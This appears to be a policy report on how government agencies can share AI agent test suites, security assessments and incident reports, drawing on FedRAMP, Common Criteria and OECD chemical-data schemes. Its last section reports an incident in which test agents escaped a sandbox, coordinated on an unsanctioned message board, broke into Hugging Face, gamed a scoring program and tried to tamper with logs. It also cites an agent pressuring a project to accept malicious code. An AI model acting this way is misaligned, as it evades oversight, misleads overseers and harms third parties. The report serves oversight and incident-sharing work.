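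DualChem, the partnership's first benchmark, came out twenty months after the announcement. It has 600 chemistry questions that could serve a good or a bad purpose, such as how to synthesize a substance. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on them, FedScoop reports. The models were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. They often judged the danger of a question differently from the experts. Even when they recognized that a question could serve a harmful purpose, they usually answered it.

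The most useful finding for other tests is that a model can recognize a risk and carry on anyway, as one agent did with the risk flags in Singapore and Korea's refund test. An agency should therefore score what the agent does, not whether it can name the rule. The test data stay hidden, as in NIST's AITE program, but the overall results are public. The same arrangement would work for at least some of CAISSI's tests.

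### What a buyer needs to be told

A benefits office has no use for most of the information the government has to protect. It needs enough to choose a product and configure it safely, but not the steps of an attack. The table below shows, for three kinds of result, what the office needs and what the government has to protect.

| Result | What the buyer needs | What can stay secret |
|---|---|---|
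| A pass | The exact version, the date, the risks tested, and whether the model had its safeguards and tools | The test questions, detailed scores and the threshold |
| A warning | The versions and settings affected, the possible harm, and whether to check past work | The working attack, and any software flaw that nobody has fixed yet |
| A required safeguard | The setting to change or the permission to remove, the deadline, and how to check that it worked | The method that testers used to get past the old safeguard |

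If government testers find that a model with command-line access can enter neighboring computer systems, the Housing Office could receive a one-page notice to remove the command line from its agent, block the agent's access to other networks and check the logs since the last update. The notice would not need to name the flaw the model exploited, so the office's technical staff could act on it that day without a security clearance.

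A safeguard like this is more useful to the office than a pass, because it changes how the office sets up the agent. A pass is also easy to misread. The NSA's threshold measures a model's capability in cyber operations, so a covered model isn't necessarily defective. It may handle housing claims reliably, while a weaker model below the threshold may often reveal fraud flags in its letters. A hurried buyer could mistake a notice that reads only "not covered" for a certificate of safety.

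Notices carry some risk, because an instruction such as removing the command line gives an attacker a hint about where to look. Officials can reduce this risk by sending a notice first to the agencies that use the model and publishing it after the developer has fixed the problem. If even a hint would be too dangerous, the government could instead tell agencies to suspend the product, as long as it also told them whether to recheck earlier decisions.

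Somebody has to turn a classified result into an unclassified notice. GSA is a natural candidate, since it manages purchases for many agencies and already has an agreement with CAISI on testing. It would need a few staff with clearances, who could write the notice with the testers and send it to every agency that uses the model. The 30-day review would give them time to do this before the model goes on sale. They would also have to confirm that the version on sale is the one the government tested, because developers can keep changing a model until its release.

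## What has sharing code between governments achieved?

An agency can act on a one-page notice the day it arrives, but it has to install a shared test suite, adapt it and keep it up to date. Much of a suite is software, including the mock databases and the scoring program. Governments have shared other kinds of software for years, so their experience gives some idea of how much work a borrowed suite would save and how much would remain.

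### How GOV.UK Notify spread

In 2015, the UK's Government Digital Service created GOV.UK Notify, which sends emails, text messages and letters for public bodies. A benefits office can use it to tell a claimant that a form has arrived, without buying or building a messaging system. Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Notify is sending messages for more than 1,500 services* (2019) reported that nearly 500 organizations were using it. By March 2023, more than 7,000 services had used it, according to Public Digital's *The international reach of UK's Notify service* (2023), which forecast that it would save the government over £35 million a year. The saving comes from sharing one running service, whose code British agencies don't need to copy.

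Other governments copied the code, which the Government Digital Service had published under an open-source license that lets anyone use and change it. *Quick win* (Easton, 2019) reports that Australia's Digital Transformation Agency produced a working prototype with four people in eight weeks, for A$150,000. Within three months of the launch, people from 47 agencies were trying it.

Canada had its own copy running within a few days in 2019, but adapting it took longer. The Canadian Digital Service (2019) had to make the product work in English and French, and it added time zones after meeting the Australian team. The Canadian Digital Service (2021) announced the beta version of its service, GC Notify, in February 2021. By then the service had federal users and one provincial user, Nova Scotia.

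The United States started later and had more trouble. In 2022, a GSA team began looking at ways to help benefits agencies reach people, and it built Notify.gov from the British code. Digital Service Network's *Simplifying How Government Communicates with the Public* reports that the team had a prototype within months, but that the code had grown over several years and its developers had not designed it for reuse. The code treated all users as being in the same time zone and used the British financial year. It also depended on hosting that did not meet US requirements, and its built-in billing and user agreements did not fit US law. Engineers had to trace how the parts depended on each other before they could safely change any of them. They dropped email and letters, replaced the British page design and cut the amount of personal data the system stored. In its first year, Notify.gov signed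 up 13 agencies, which sent more than 400,000 messages in over 20 languages.

### Whether improvements flowed back

The teams talked to each other, and Australia's advice helped Canada. In a Public Digital article, a former manager of the Canadian team writes that every version could adopt improvements made to any other, but doesn't say how often this happened.

At least one useful improvement seems not to have reached the original British code. Canada had added time zones to its copy by November 2019, but about three years later the American team found only one in the British code and had to solve a problem that Canada had already solved. The British team had little reason to adopt the change, because the UK has a single time zone. Each government maintained its own copy, and nobody was responsible for maintaining a shared version.

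When countries keep separate copies of the code, a fault that one country introduces doesn't stop messages in another. But if the Pensions Office and the Housing Office each kept their own copy of a test suite, a fix that one office made to a faulty task might never reach the other.

### What the copies cost, and which ones lasted

Public Digital says that GC Notify could reach every Canadian for as little as $4,000 a month. CFJC Today's *You’ve got mail* (2019) gives this as the estimated cost of sending 29.5 million emails a month, or about a hundredth of a cent each. The figure can't include much staff time, given what Australia spent on four people for eight weeks. Anyone who budgets for a shared test suite could make the same mistake by counting the computing cost of each run but leaving out the cost of the people who maintain the tasks.

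Canada's copy, GC Notify, grew from 321 services in early 2023 to 971 by July 2026 and has sent 355 million notifications, according to the Government of Canada. Australia had retired its copy by 2023. The future of the American copy is unclear, since Digital Service Network describes it as pausing its expansion in one place and resuming it in another.

All three began with the same code, so the code alone cannot explain the difference. Public Digital gives much of the credit to Canada's decision to fund permanent in-house teams. That is plausible, but three cases are too few to rule out other causes, such as cheaper commercial products or a change of government.

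### X-Road and its single shared version

Estonia and Finland share X-Road, software that lets public bodies exchange records securely. For example, a benefits office can get a claimant's address from the population register instead of asking the claimant. Estonia has used X-Road since 2001, and Finland adopted it in the 2010s. In 2017, the two governments founded the Nordic Institute for Interoperability Solutions to develop the core software, and Iceland later joined the institute. Each country still runs its own system and decides who may connect to it.

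Under this arrangement, an improvement that Finland needs goes into the same core that Estonia uses. The members have to agree on priorities and pay for a joint institute, and a mistake in the core can affect all of them. They had a stronger reason to keep sharing code than the governments that used Notify, because a Canadian messaging service never has to work with a British one. Estonia and Finland connected their systems in 2018 so that their agencies could exchange records across the border, which requires compatible software.

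In this respect a test suite is more like X-Road. If the Housing Office changes a task or a scoring rule in its copy, the suite may still work, but its results are no longer comparable with those of the Pensions Office. The offices would need a common core that none of them changes alone, and a separate place for their own tasks.

### The American rules on sharing code

In its 2016 *Federal Source Code Policy*, OMB told federal agencies to share their new custom-built code with each other and to release at least 20% of it to the public in a three-year pilot. OMB planned to check progress mainly by examining the agencies' code collections and their inventories on Code.gov.

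The Department of Defense had released less than 10% of its custom code when GAO audited it in 2019, well short of the 20% target, MeriTalk reported. GAO's *Information Technology* (2019) found that the department also had no measure of the pilot's performance. Officials from eight of the eleven department components that GAO interviewed considered the risks of open-source software manageable, while those from the other three thought that security concerns could limit its use. GAO recommended that the department meet the target, then closed the recommendation because the pilot had expired.

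Other agencies also ignored parts of the policy. More than eight years after OMB issued it, 13 agencies still listed no inventory on Code.gov, according to Federal News Network's *Agencies required to share custom software under new law*. There were some successes, such as a reusable website tool that GSA staff estimated was saving agencies $100,000 per project. But the 20% target measured how much code agencies released, so an agency could have met it with code that nobody else wanted.

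In response, U.S. Congress' *Source Code Harmonization and Reuse in Information Technology Act* (2024), or SHARE IT Act, became law in December 2024. It requires agencies to store new custom code and its documentation where other federal employees can get them, obtain the necessary rights from contractors and publish a description of the code. Agencies must also report how often others reuse the code, whether anyone maintains it and whether users can suggest improvements. These are much better measures than the percentage of code released. The Act provides no additional money, and it exempts classified code, code whose release would endanger someone's privacy and several other categories.

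The Act would probably cover much of a federal test suite. The US health department's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* says the law applies to data analysis code and internal scripts as well as finished applications. A mock claims database and a scoring program written by agency staff seem to qualify, unless they were only an experiment. The vendor's agent does not qualify, because the Act excludes commercial software and the scripts that configure it. An agency could therefore comply by sharing its suite but not the configuration record that other agencies need to interpret its results.

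OMB's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), is broader in one respect, because it tells agencies to reuse "assessments of AI performance" as well as code. But its section on sharing gives no instructions for sharing assessments, so an agency that wants another agency's assessment still has to find out that it exists and ask for it.

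### How agencies have carried out the SHARE IT Act

The health department, its disease control agency and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) met the deadline of July 21, 2025, according to GovCIO Media's *New SHARE IT Act Mandates Federal Code Sharing to Cut Software Costs*. The health department also offers other agencies a free web form that creates the required description of a project and a free program that updates it automatically, according to its *Enabling Reuse of Federal Source Code*.

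The Interior Department was slower. Agencies had until June 2025 to write their policies, but its officials did not sign the *2025 Open-Source Software Policy* (2025) until January and February 2026. The policy covers only code that the department writes or revises after that, or buys under later contracts. The Act also requires OMB to issue guidance for all agencies. As of July 2026, the White House list of OMB memoranda included none with the Act in its title, though OMB may have given guidance in another form.

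In late August 2026, *Federal Agency Source Code Repositories*, the official status page on the government's Data.gov site, listed 61 federal bodies and marked every one "Not yet reported". At least one of them, the health department, does share code, and the list even includes GSA, which runs the site. The page is therefore better evidence of the state of the catalog than of how much code agencies share. An official looking for code to reuse would have found little help there. In March 2026, *Sharing America's Code*, a Code.gov catalog site, was also still labeled "work in progress".

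No government-wide figures on reuse under the Act appear to be public, and the predicted savings are rough. Remy DeCausemaker, the open-source lead at CMS, said in July 2025 that reusing 1% of existing code would save $5 million, 10% about $25 million and 50% about $250 million. The 10% estimate is half the $50 million that the 1% rate would give. GAO must send Congress an assessment of the Act by December 23, 2026, which may provide the first independent evidence.

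### Sharing on request in Europe

The European Union's Interoperable Europe Act, a regulation from 2024, requires public bodies to share software and other tools that support digital public services across borders when another public body asks for them. The owner has to supply the documentation and, where applicable, the source code. It may refuse if a third party holds the rights and doesn't allow sharing, or for reasons such as national security.

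Answering requests takes less work than listing every piece of code, but an office can only ask for software it has heard of. The law would also cover few benefits tests. A test suite for pension claims by people who have worked in several countries might qualify, but one for the Housing Office's rent limits probably would not.

### What would make a shared test suite work

Like GC Notify, a suite needs a permanent team, and it may be harder to maintain because benefit rules change, vendors update their agents and test environments break. If the Pensions Office pays for the first version and nobody pays to update it, the Housing Office may soon be testing its agent against last year's rules.

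The documentation has to state the suite's assumptions. The American engineers eventually found the British financial year built into the Notify code, but such an assumption would be harder to notice in a test. If the Pensions Office's scoring program checked answers against one national rate, for example, it would mark an agent wrong for correctly applying a district's limit to a housing claim, and the office might reject a good product.

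A catalog entry should let an official judge in a few minutes whether a suite is worth trying. The health department's standard description includes a project's name, purpose, license and approximate hours of labor, which gives other agencies an idea of what building their own would cost. An entry for a test suite should also list the type of claim, the language, the permissions it tests, the date of its last run and any known faults. Agencies also need a reason to fill it in. Nextgov's *Agencies are missing a step to share information on better AI acquisition* (2026) reports that officials GAO interviewed about buying AI said current policies give them no incentive to collect and share information. Reporting how often others reuse a suite, as the SHARE IT Act requires for code, would at least give its developers some credit.

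Small agencies may be better off without their own copy of the code. Most British public bodies that use Notify have never worked with its code, and Singapore's Litmus lets agencies run common safety tests in a similar way. One office could run the shared core as a service, while the others send it the local tasks that only they can write. The Disability Office, for example, could contribute scanned medical reports about invented patients without employing anyone to maintain the software.

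The history of code reuse is only a partial guide to sharing tests, because a test can lose its value if vendors train their agents on the answers. Notify, by contrast, delivers messages just as well after thousands of strangers have read its code. Agencies can publish the mock database and mailbox and keep the tasks and answers in a private collection. The SHARE IT Act allows this, because code that other federal employees can access doesn't have to be public.

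The other difference is that people soon notice a broken copy of Notify, because messages fail to arrive, whereas a broken test still produces a score that may look reasonable. Before the Housing Office uses a borrowed suite to choose an agent, its caseworkers should prepare a few dozen completed claims, some with deliberate errors, and check that the scoring program distinguishes the correct claims from the incorrect ones.

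## How well has reuse of security and safety assessments worked?

The Housing Office could skip some tests if it relied on the Pensions Office's results instead of only borrowing a test suite, which it would still have to run. Public bodies already rely on each other's assessments of cloud services, security products and chemicals. These schemes show what an office must know about a test and the tester before it can skip its own testing.

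### How FedRAMP lets agencies reuse an assessment

FedRAMP, the US security program for cloud services, began in 2011 with the slogan "do once, use many times". Before that, agencies each vetted cloud services separately and sometimes interpreted the same federal requirements differently, according to ProPublica.

Suppose the three benefits offices were US federal agencies and the vendor ran its agent as a cloud service. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) describes the usual steps. The vendor writes a security plan that lists its controls, such as encrypting claimants' records and limiting who can open them. It hires an approved outside firm to test the controls and report the results, then sets dates for fixing the weaknesses the firm found. The Pensions Office, as the sponsor, reviews this package, decides whether it can accept the remaining risk and, if so, issues an authorization to operate.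 Finally, FedRAMP's staff at GSA review the assessment and list the service on a public marketplace.

The Housing Office can then use the same package. Since December 2022, federal law has required it to do so where practicable. The U.S. Code's *Roles and responsibilities of agencies* requires an agency to look for an existing authorization before it starts its own, and presumes that the existing assessment is adequate. The agency remains responsible for the security of its systems, and its head may find a demonstrable need for stricter requirements. If an agency finds the package substantially deficient, it must document its reasons. The law expires in December 2027 unless Congress extends it.

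The program's current rules (FedRAMP, 2026) also limit what the Housing Office may ask of the vendor. The office can ask for clarification, but it can't demand additional security material unless its head or a delegate finds a demonstrable need and notifies FedRAMP. The office reuses the assessment but must still issue its own authorization.

After authorization, the vendor keeps looking for new weaknesses, and outside firms reassess the service periodically. Most services on the older route scan for weaknesses once a month. In June 2026, FedRAMP (2026) called this insufficient and said stricter rules would start on December 7, with a grace period until March.

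Monitoring also requires vendors to read the messages they are sent. In 2025, many vendors missed FedRAMP's messages about an emergency directive because their inboxes were poorly maintained. FedRAMP now tests the inboxes every quarter. In July 2026, 652 services responded and 10 did not, even after several reminders, so FedRAMP began the process of revoking the status of those 10. Agencies that pool warnings about agents could copy this test at little expense.

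### What GAO found about reuse and cost

Agencies have reused many assessments. The 24 major federal agencies used 390 FedRAMP authorizations in June 2017 and 926 in July 2019, according to GAO's *Cloud Computing Security* (2019). By April 2023 they were using 1,478. FedRAMP had authorized 300 services by then, so on average about five of these agencies used each service. Six agencies used at least 100 authorizations each, while 13 used fewer than 50.

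A bill in the U.S. Congress cites GSA data showing more than 2,700 reuses by late 2021. This count may differ from others because GSA included smaller agencies or counted the parts of a department separately. According to FedRAMP (2026), the marketplace stopped showing reuse figures to the public in July 2026. All these figures measure how often agencies accepted an assessment, not whether the assessment was right.

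Many agencies also bypassed FedRAMP, although OMB required them to use it. In 2019, 15 of the 24 agencies told GAO that they did not always use it. One had 90 unauthorized cloud services, and the other 14 had 157 between them. In late 2022, nine agencies still reported using such services, including GSA, which runs the program. Officials at two departments said that some services met a special need or were older than the program. GAO partly blamed OMB, which had not adequately monitored compliance.

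GAO could not establish how much money reuse saves. Agencies' estimates of the cost of sponsoring one service ranged from $12,000 to $706,000, and vendors' estimates of their own costs ranged from $300,000 to $3.7 million. Much of this spread comes from differences in which costs were counted. One vendor's figure of about $367,000 covered only the outside assessor, while another's figure of $3 million also covered its staff, contractors and upgrades. The Labor Department did not track its costs at all. Agencies that pool agent tests could avoid this problem by agreeing at the start which costs to record.

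### What happened when agencies did not wait for the review

In 2026, ProPublica published an investigation of GCC High, a set of Microsoft cloud services for sensitive government data. The Justice Department authorized the product in early 2020, after an outside firm had assessed it, and FedRAMP began its own review that April. The reviewers asked for diagrams showing where the system encrypted data as it moved between servers. They still did not have the diagrams after 480 hours of work and 18 technical sessions, and FedRAMP ended the review in October 2023.

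A second team tried again in 2024 but got through only two of GCC High's many services. It reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorized the product anyway that December, with conditions and a warning to agencies about unknown risks. FedRAMP's rules had let agencies use GCC High during the review, and the team noted that a refusal would affect several of them, so each agency that relied on the Justice Department's decision had made it harder for FedRAMP to refuse.

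The investigation also raises doubts about the outside assessors, because the vendor chooses and pays them. GSA says there is no inherent conflict of interest for auditors who meet professional expectations. A former reviewer said two firms, Coalfire and Kratos, had privately told FedRAMP that they could not get the information they needed from Microsoft. Kratos stands by its assessment and denies that it would approve a product it could not fully vet. Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation and that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams. ProPublica relied partly on anonymous sources but also reviewed internal documents, including the second team's findings. Those findings show that the reviewers lacked information, but they do not establish that GCC High was insecure.

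### FedRAMP 20x and AI services

FedRAMP was also slow. In late 2024, authorizations took more than a year and sometimes almost two, and little more than 350 services had completed the process in 13 years, according to FedRAMP (2025). GSA announced a new route, called 20x, in March 2025. FedRAMP describes the older route, Rev5, as an assessment at one point in time, based mainly on paperwork. Under 20x, vendors set up automated checks of their security, such as a daily check for unencrypted databases, and keep the results up to date.

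FedRAMP became much faster. It completed 144 authorizations in fiscal 2025 across both routes, according to its timeline. In the first 20x pilot, for low-risk uses, it initially authorized 12 of 26 submissions, and in the second, for moderate-risk uses, 8 of 14. It later authorized more in both. However, FedRAMP (2026) acknowledges that assessors in the second pilot were unsure how deeply they had to test. Automated checks provide more recent evidence, but someone still has to decide whether those checks are sufficient. ProPublica reports that FedRAMP has only about two dozen employees and a $10 million budget, its lowest in a decade.

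FedRAMP opened 20x to all vendors in June 2026 and set June 2027 as the end of new Rev5 applications (FedRAMP, *Propelling Change*, 2026). It also now calls its own approvals "certification" instead of "authorization", to avoid confusion with an agency's authorization to operate (Davis Wright Tremaine, *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026*, 2026). A FedRAMP official said that certification is "not a blanket approval" for any use an agency likes (quoted in Fitzgerald, *FedRAMP 20x*, 2026).

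AI services were among the first to benefit. GSA (2025) announced in August that FedRAMP would prioritize chat services for federal workers. To qualify, a service had to keep customers' data separate, offer features such as central control of user accounts, and have either demand from at least five major agencies or a recommendation from the government's council of chief information officers. FedRAMP (2025) lists no criteria for the accuracy of the answers. In October 2026, an AI product from Perplexity received the first full 20x certification for moderate-risk uses. An earlier copy of its marketplace page, FedRAMP's *Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform*, showed one authorization and no reuses, but FedRAMP had certified it only that February, for low-risk uses.

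ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on the priority list. OpenAI (2026) announced in April that ChatGPT Enterprise and OpenAI's programming interface had received moderate-level authorization, so agencies could review the existing evidence "without starting from scratch". According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*, the authorized web version differs from the commercial one in that it has only a chat mode and searches stored copies of web pages. An agency's test of commercial ChatGPT may therefore not apply to it. The programming interface receives new model versions as OpenAI releases them but does not offer legacy models. OMB suggests that agencies go back to the model they tested if a new version falls short, but agencies using this interface may be unable to do so.

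FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) treats a new model as a fairly ordinary change. If a vendor adds one to an approved AI service without exposing federal data to new services, it must notify customers within 10 business days after finishing. If it adds an AI capability that uses federal data in a new way, such as training on it, it must notify them 30 business days beforehand. These rules make sense for data security, because the new model may run on the same servers behind the same controls. But a new model can change every decision a benefits agent makes. If the vendor switched the Housing Office to the new model at once, the agent could process claims for two weeks before the office learned of the change.

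### Certificates for security products

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. A vendor states what its product protects against, a licensed laboratory tests the claim, and a national certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, about thirty countries accept such certificates as if their own bodies had issued them. Only some members, including the United States, Germany and Japan, also issue certificates, so a country without laboratories can still benefit.

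The standard has seven assurance levels, from basic testing to mathematical verification of the design. Members used to recognize certificates up to level 4. Since 2014, they have generally recognized them only up to level 2, unless the evaluation follows a collaborative protection profile. Such a profile sets out the security requirements and tests that governments, vendors and laboratories have agreed on for one type of product.

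At higher levels, evaluators study more of the design and attempt harder attacks, so the result depends more on their skill and judgment. A government can't easily tell whether a foreign laboratory tried hard enough. A profile reduces this problem by specifying the tests in detail, so two laboratories should reach the same verdict on the same product. Members also send experts to assess each other's certification bodies.

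A certificate covers one version of a product in one configuration. For a minor change, the vendor can submit an analysis of its effects, but a major change needs a new evaluation. This makes it clear what the certificate covers, though the vendor may already be selling a newer version by the time the certificate is issued.

There is little evidence of how much security the scheme adds. GAO examined the American part in 2006 and found that it lacked performance measures. Demanding evaluations can also miss serious faults. In 2017, researchers discovered that Infineon chips generated weak encryption keys, although the chips had passed Common Criteria evaluations at high levels. Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on about 750,000 identity cards.

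### Mutual acceptance of chemical safety data

The most developed of the three schemes covers safety tests of chemicals such as pesticides. In 1981, the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, adopted a binding decision on the Mutual Acceptance of Data. If a laboratory in one member country tests a chemical under the agreed conditions, regulators in the other members must accept the data. Several non-members, including India and Brazil, have also joined the scheme.

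The first condition is that the laboratory follows an OECD test guideline. In one such test, laboratory staff expose groups of fish to several concentrations of a chemical for 96 hours and estimate the concentration that kills half of them. The second condition is Good Laboratory Practice, a set of rules for planning, carrying out and recording studies. A named person is responsible for each study, separate quality staff check the work, and the laboratory keeps the raw data. The United States introduced such rules in the 1970s after investigators found fabricated results at Industrial Bio-Test, a large commercial laboratory.

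Governments inspect the laboratories and audit some of the studies. Teams from other countries evaluate each national inspection program, and a regulator that doubts a foreign study can ask for an audit. Companies usually pay for the tests, as cloud vendors do under FedRAMP, but here a government inspector can compare the report with the raw data.

Governments must accept the data, but each still decides which tests it requires and whether a chemical is safe enough to sell. Following Good Laboratory Practice doesn't guarantee a good test. Some scientists who study bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, have objected that regulators give too much weight to studies that follow the rules but use insensitive methods.

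In 2019, the OECD estimated that its chemicals program, of which mutual acceptance is the core, saves governments and companies more than €309 million a year. It estimated the cost of the repeated tests and other duplicated work that would occur without the program, then subtracted the cost of running it. The estimate used information from governments and industry on what the tests cost and how many new chemicals companies register in several countries. The OECD runs the program it was evaluating, and nobody can directly observe how many tests companies would otherwise have repeated.

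The estimated savings from sharing depend heavily on what each office would otherwise have spent. Suppose the Pensions Office spends $100,000 on testing its agent, and the other two offices use the results. They each spend $30,000 on local tests, and sharing costs another $20,000, so reusing the results costs $80,000 in total. If each would otherwise have spent $100,000, sharing saves $120,000. If each would have spent only $50,000, it saves $20,000. The offices should therefore write down their testing plans and budgets before they start to share.

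### The three schemes compared

| | FedRAMP | Common Criteria arrangement | Mutual Acceptance of Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| What members share | Security documents and test results | Certificates for particular product versions | Data from laboratory studies |
| Who checks the tester | FedRAMP, which can order an assessor to correct its work | National certification bodies, which other members assess | Government inspectors, whose programs other countries evaluate |
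| Whether acceptance is binding | The law presumes the assessment adequate, but each agency decides on use | Members commit to recognition within limits, but without legal force | Yes for the data, no for the conclusions |
| How the scheme handles changes | Monitoring, with notice before or after a change, depending on its type | Analysis of minor changes, new evaluation after major ones | A different chemical generally needs its own data |
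| Measured results | 1,478 uses by 24 agencies in April 2023, but too little cost data to calculate savings | Many certificates, but little evidence of their effect on security | More than €309 million a year for the whole chemicals program, by the OECD's estimate |

### What carries over to agents

Chemical test data stay useful for years because the chemical stays the same. A sound 2010 study of a pesticide ingredient can still inform a decision today, and a chemist can check that a new sample is the same substance. Agents, however, change with every update, and Abraham and Bucknall found that outsiders often can't confirm which model a provider is serving. An agency that relies on another's test therefore needs a record showing that its agent's configuration matches the one tested, and a way to learn of changes before they go live.

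Differences in an agent's behavior between runs are less of an obstacle. Toxicologists face a similar problem, because two fish in the same tank can respond differently to the same dose. They therefore test groups of animals, compare them with untreated ones and report the uncertainty. Testers of agents can do much the same by agreeing on the number of runs and reporting a margin of error.

Like agents, cloud services change often, but many of their controls are easier to check. An assessor can check whether a database is encrypted, and the answer is the same for every agency that uses it. To find out whether an agent will apply the right rent limit, testers have to give it claims and watch what it does, and the results depend on the Housing Office's own rules, records and permissions.

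A presumption of adequacy would therefore suit only part of an agent's assessment. The Housing Office could accept another agency's finding that the vendor keeps customers' data separate or that the logs record every tool call, if both agencies use the same version and settings. It should not presume that the Pensions Office's 5% failure rate holds for housing claims. A rule like FedRAMP's limit on extra demands would be harmful here because the Housing Office would need special permission to ask the vendor for evidence about rent limits.

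Agencies could make more of the results reusable by using the Common Criteria as a model. Benefits agencies could write a profile for agents that process claims, specifying the tasks, the number of runs, the step limit and how to count unfinished runs. Singapore's and Korea's set-ups differed on some of these points. Agencies would accept each other's results on the profile and test everything outside it themselves. They would also have to revise the profile as agents gain new abilities, or it would soon leave out the failures that matter most.

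Agencies could inspect testers, as in the chemicals scheme. An inspector could choose a few runs at random, compare the logs with the reported scores and repeat some of the tests. This would be useful even if the vendor paid for the testing, because the tester would know that someone might check its work. The inspector would need the full logs, so testers would have to keep them longer than USAi does by default.

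FedRAMP's requirement to document why an existing assessment is deficient is also worth copying. If the Housing Office rejects the Pensions Office's result because the tests included no scanned documents, the Disability Office learns that it has to test them too. To avoid repeating what happened with GCC High, agencies could limit a new agent to a small trial at one office until the shared assessment is complete. The assessors could then reject the agent without disrupting several agencies' work.

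## How can incident reports and red-team findings be shared?

Agencies need separate arrangements for sharing incident reports and red-team findings, which are usually more urgent than test scores and more useful to attackers. An office that discovers how to trick an AI agent that handles benefits should warn other agencies the same day. Such a warning usually goes out before anyone knows the cause or the extent of the harm, and it can help criminals repeat the attack.

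### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards and confined the agents to an environment without direct internet access. The agents got out through a flaw in a supporting program. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, an unreleased research model was responsible for most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

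Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had used an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. According to Mission Local, the investigators could examine only the period from June 26 to July 13 and agreed not to assess how well OpenAI had responded. METR has since said that investigators of such incidents need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts and interview staff, The Decoder reports.

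Even this limited investigation changed the explanation. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, the agents found a way to cheat on their test within four hours, then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting it, and even tried to tamper with logs. In early accounts, they had broken in to get the test answers. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face also had to correct its account of how long the attack lasted and which outside parties were involved. Hugging Face's first notice advised users to replace their access keys. That advice would have given an agency no reason to check whether it could trust its own agents' logs.

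OpenAI had missed earlier signs. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call let the test continue. On July 5, responders found that agents had taken control of the supporting program. The next day, OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, the program's maker. It also blocked that route and resumed testing on July 7. On July 8, agents began to exploit a different flaw in the same program. Some staff knew about the message board by then, but the incident response leaders did not understand its importance. A warning therefore has to reach someone who can act on it, and fixing one flaw does not prove that the product is safe.

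### Which governments heard, and when

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) said the company had reported the attack to law enforcement. The company did not yet know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI made the connection on July 20, and told Hugging Face that day and the public on July 21.

On July 23, a White House official said that Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, had been briefed on the OpenAI agent (Reuters, *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*, 2026). It is unclear who briefed him. The National (2026) could not establish whether OpenAI had notified federal cybersecurity agencies, and the FBI declined to comment. Around the end of July, the European Commission said OpenAI had briefed it, SBS reports.

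Members of Congress had more trouble getting information. On July 31, the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House cybersecurity subcommittee were still asking for a briefing in a letter (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). In September, Representative Greg Casar complained that OpenAI had replied to his questions without naming any government agency or law enforcement body it had informed. Casar (2026) also asked how often OpenAI's models had gained unauthorized internet access.

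There appears to be no public record of a separate notice to the agencies that buy OpenAI's products. Federal agencies had been able to use ChatGPT Enterprise under a FedRAMP authorization since April, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on July 9, so some agencies may have been using that model when the incident became public. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customers' data or its products, and that the agents in the test lacked the safeguards included in the version it sells. Agencies may have had nothing urgent to do, but a short notice could have confirmed this and listed which safeguards to keep on.

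FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, responded at a conference on July 23 by saying that companies that could not fix dangerous flaws within days should not sell to the government. According to Nextgov's *After Hugging Face breach, FedRAMP chief tells slow-to-patch vendors to stay out* (2026), FedRAMP expects vendors to start reducing the risk from the most serious flaws within two or four days, depending on the possible harm. Waterman announced no enforcement action. His speech put pressure on vendors but did not help agencies decide what to change in their own agents.

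Public warnings did not prevent similar accidents. CyberScoop reports that on July 29, eight days after OpenAI's announcement, a misconfigured test at Irregular, an outside testing company, let OpenAI's models onto the internet, where they attacked a real website. UK AISI, a government tester, found 19 unsanctioned actions by agents in its own cybersecurity tests, according to Pinsent Masons. In the most serious case, an agent created fake identities to pressure an open-source project into accepting malicious code. UK AISI published the finding even though it knew of no real-world harm. Agencies that pool tests should likewise report incidents that happen during testing, because another office may be about to run the same test.

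### Where incident reports go now

As of July 2025, only China and the EU had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). In February 2025, the OECD published a voluntary reporting framework that governments can use to make their reports comparable. Its 29 criteria include the harm, the people affected and the AI system's task.

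The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems separately from the models inside them. It classifies a system that helps decide who gets public benefits as "high-risk". A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) explains that providers of high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, so in practice this duty will apply to benefits agents from December 2, 2027. An office that discovers a serious incident will then have to tell the provider and the authorities, but not other offices that use the same agent.

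Since August 2025, developers of the most capable models have had to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026).

It is less clear which incidents count. The Act's definition covers death, serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the break-in at Hugging Face might not qualify, because property seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they aren't binding. OpenAI did report the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office. It did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded a public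 store of software packages, and it has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

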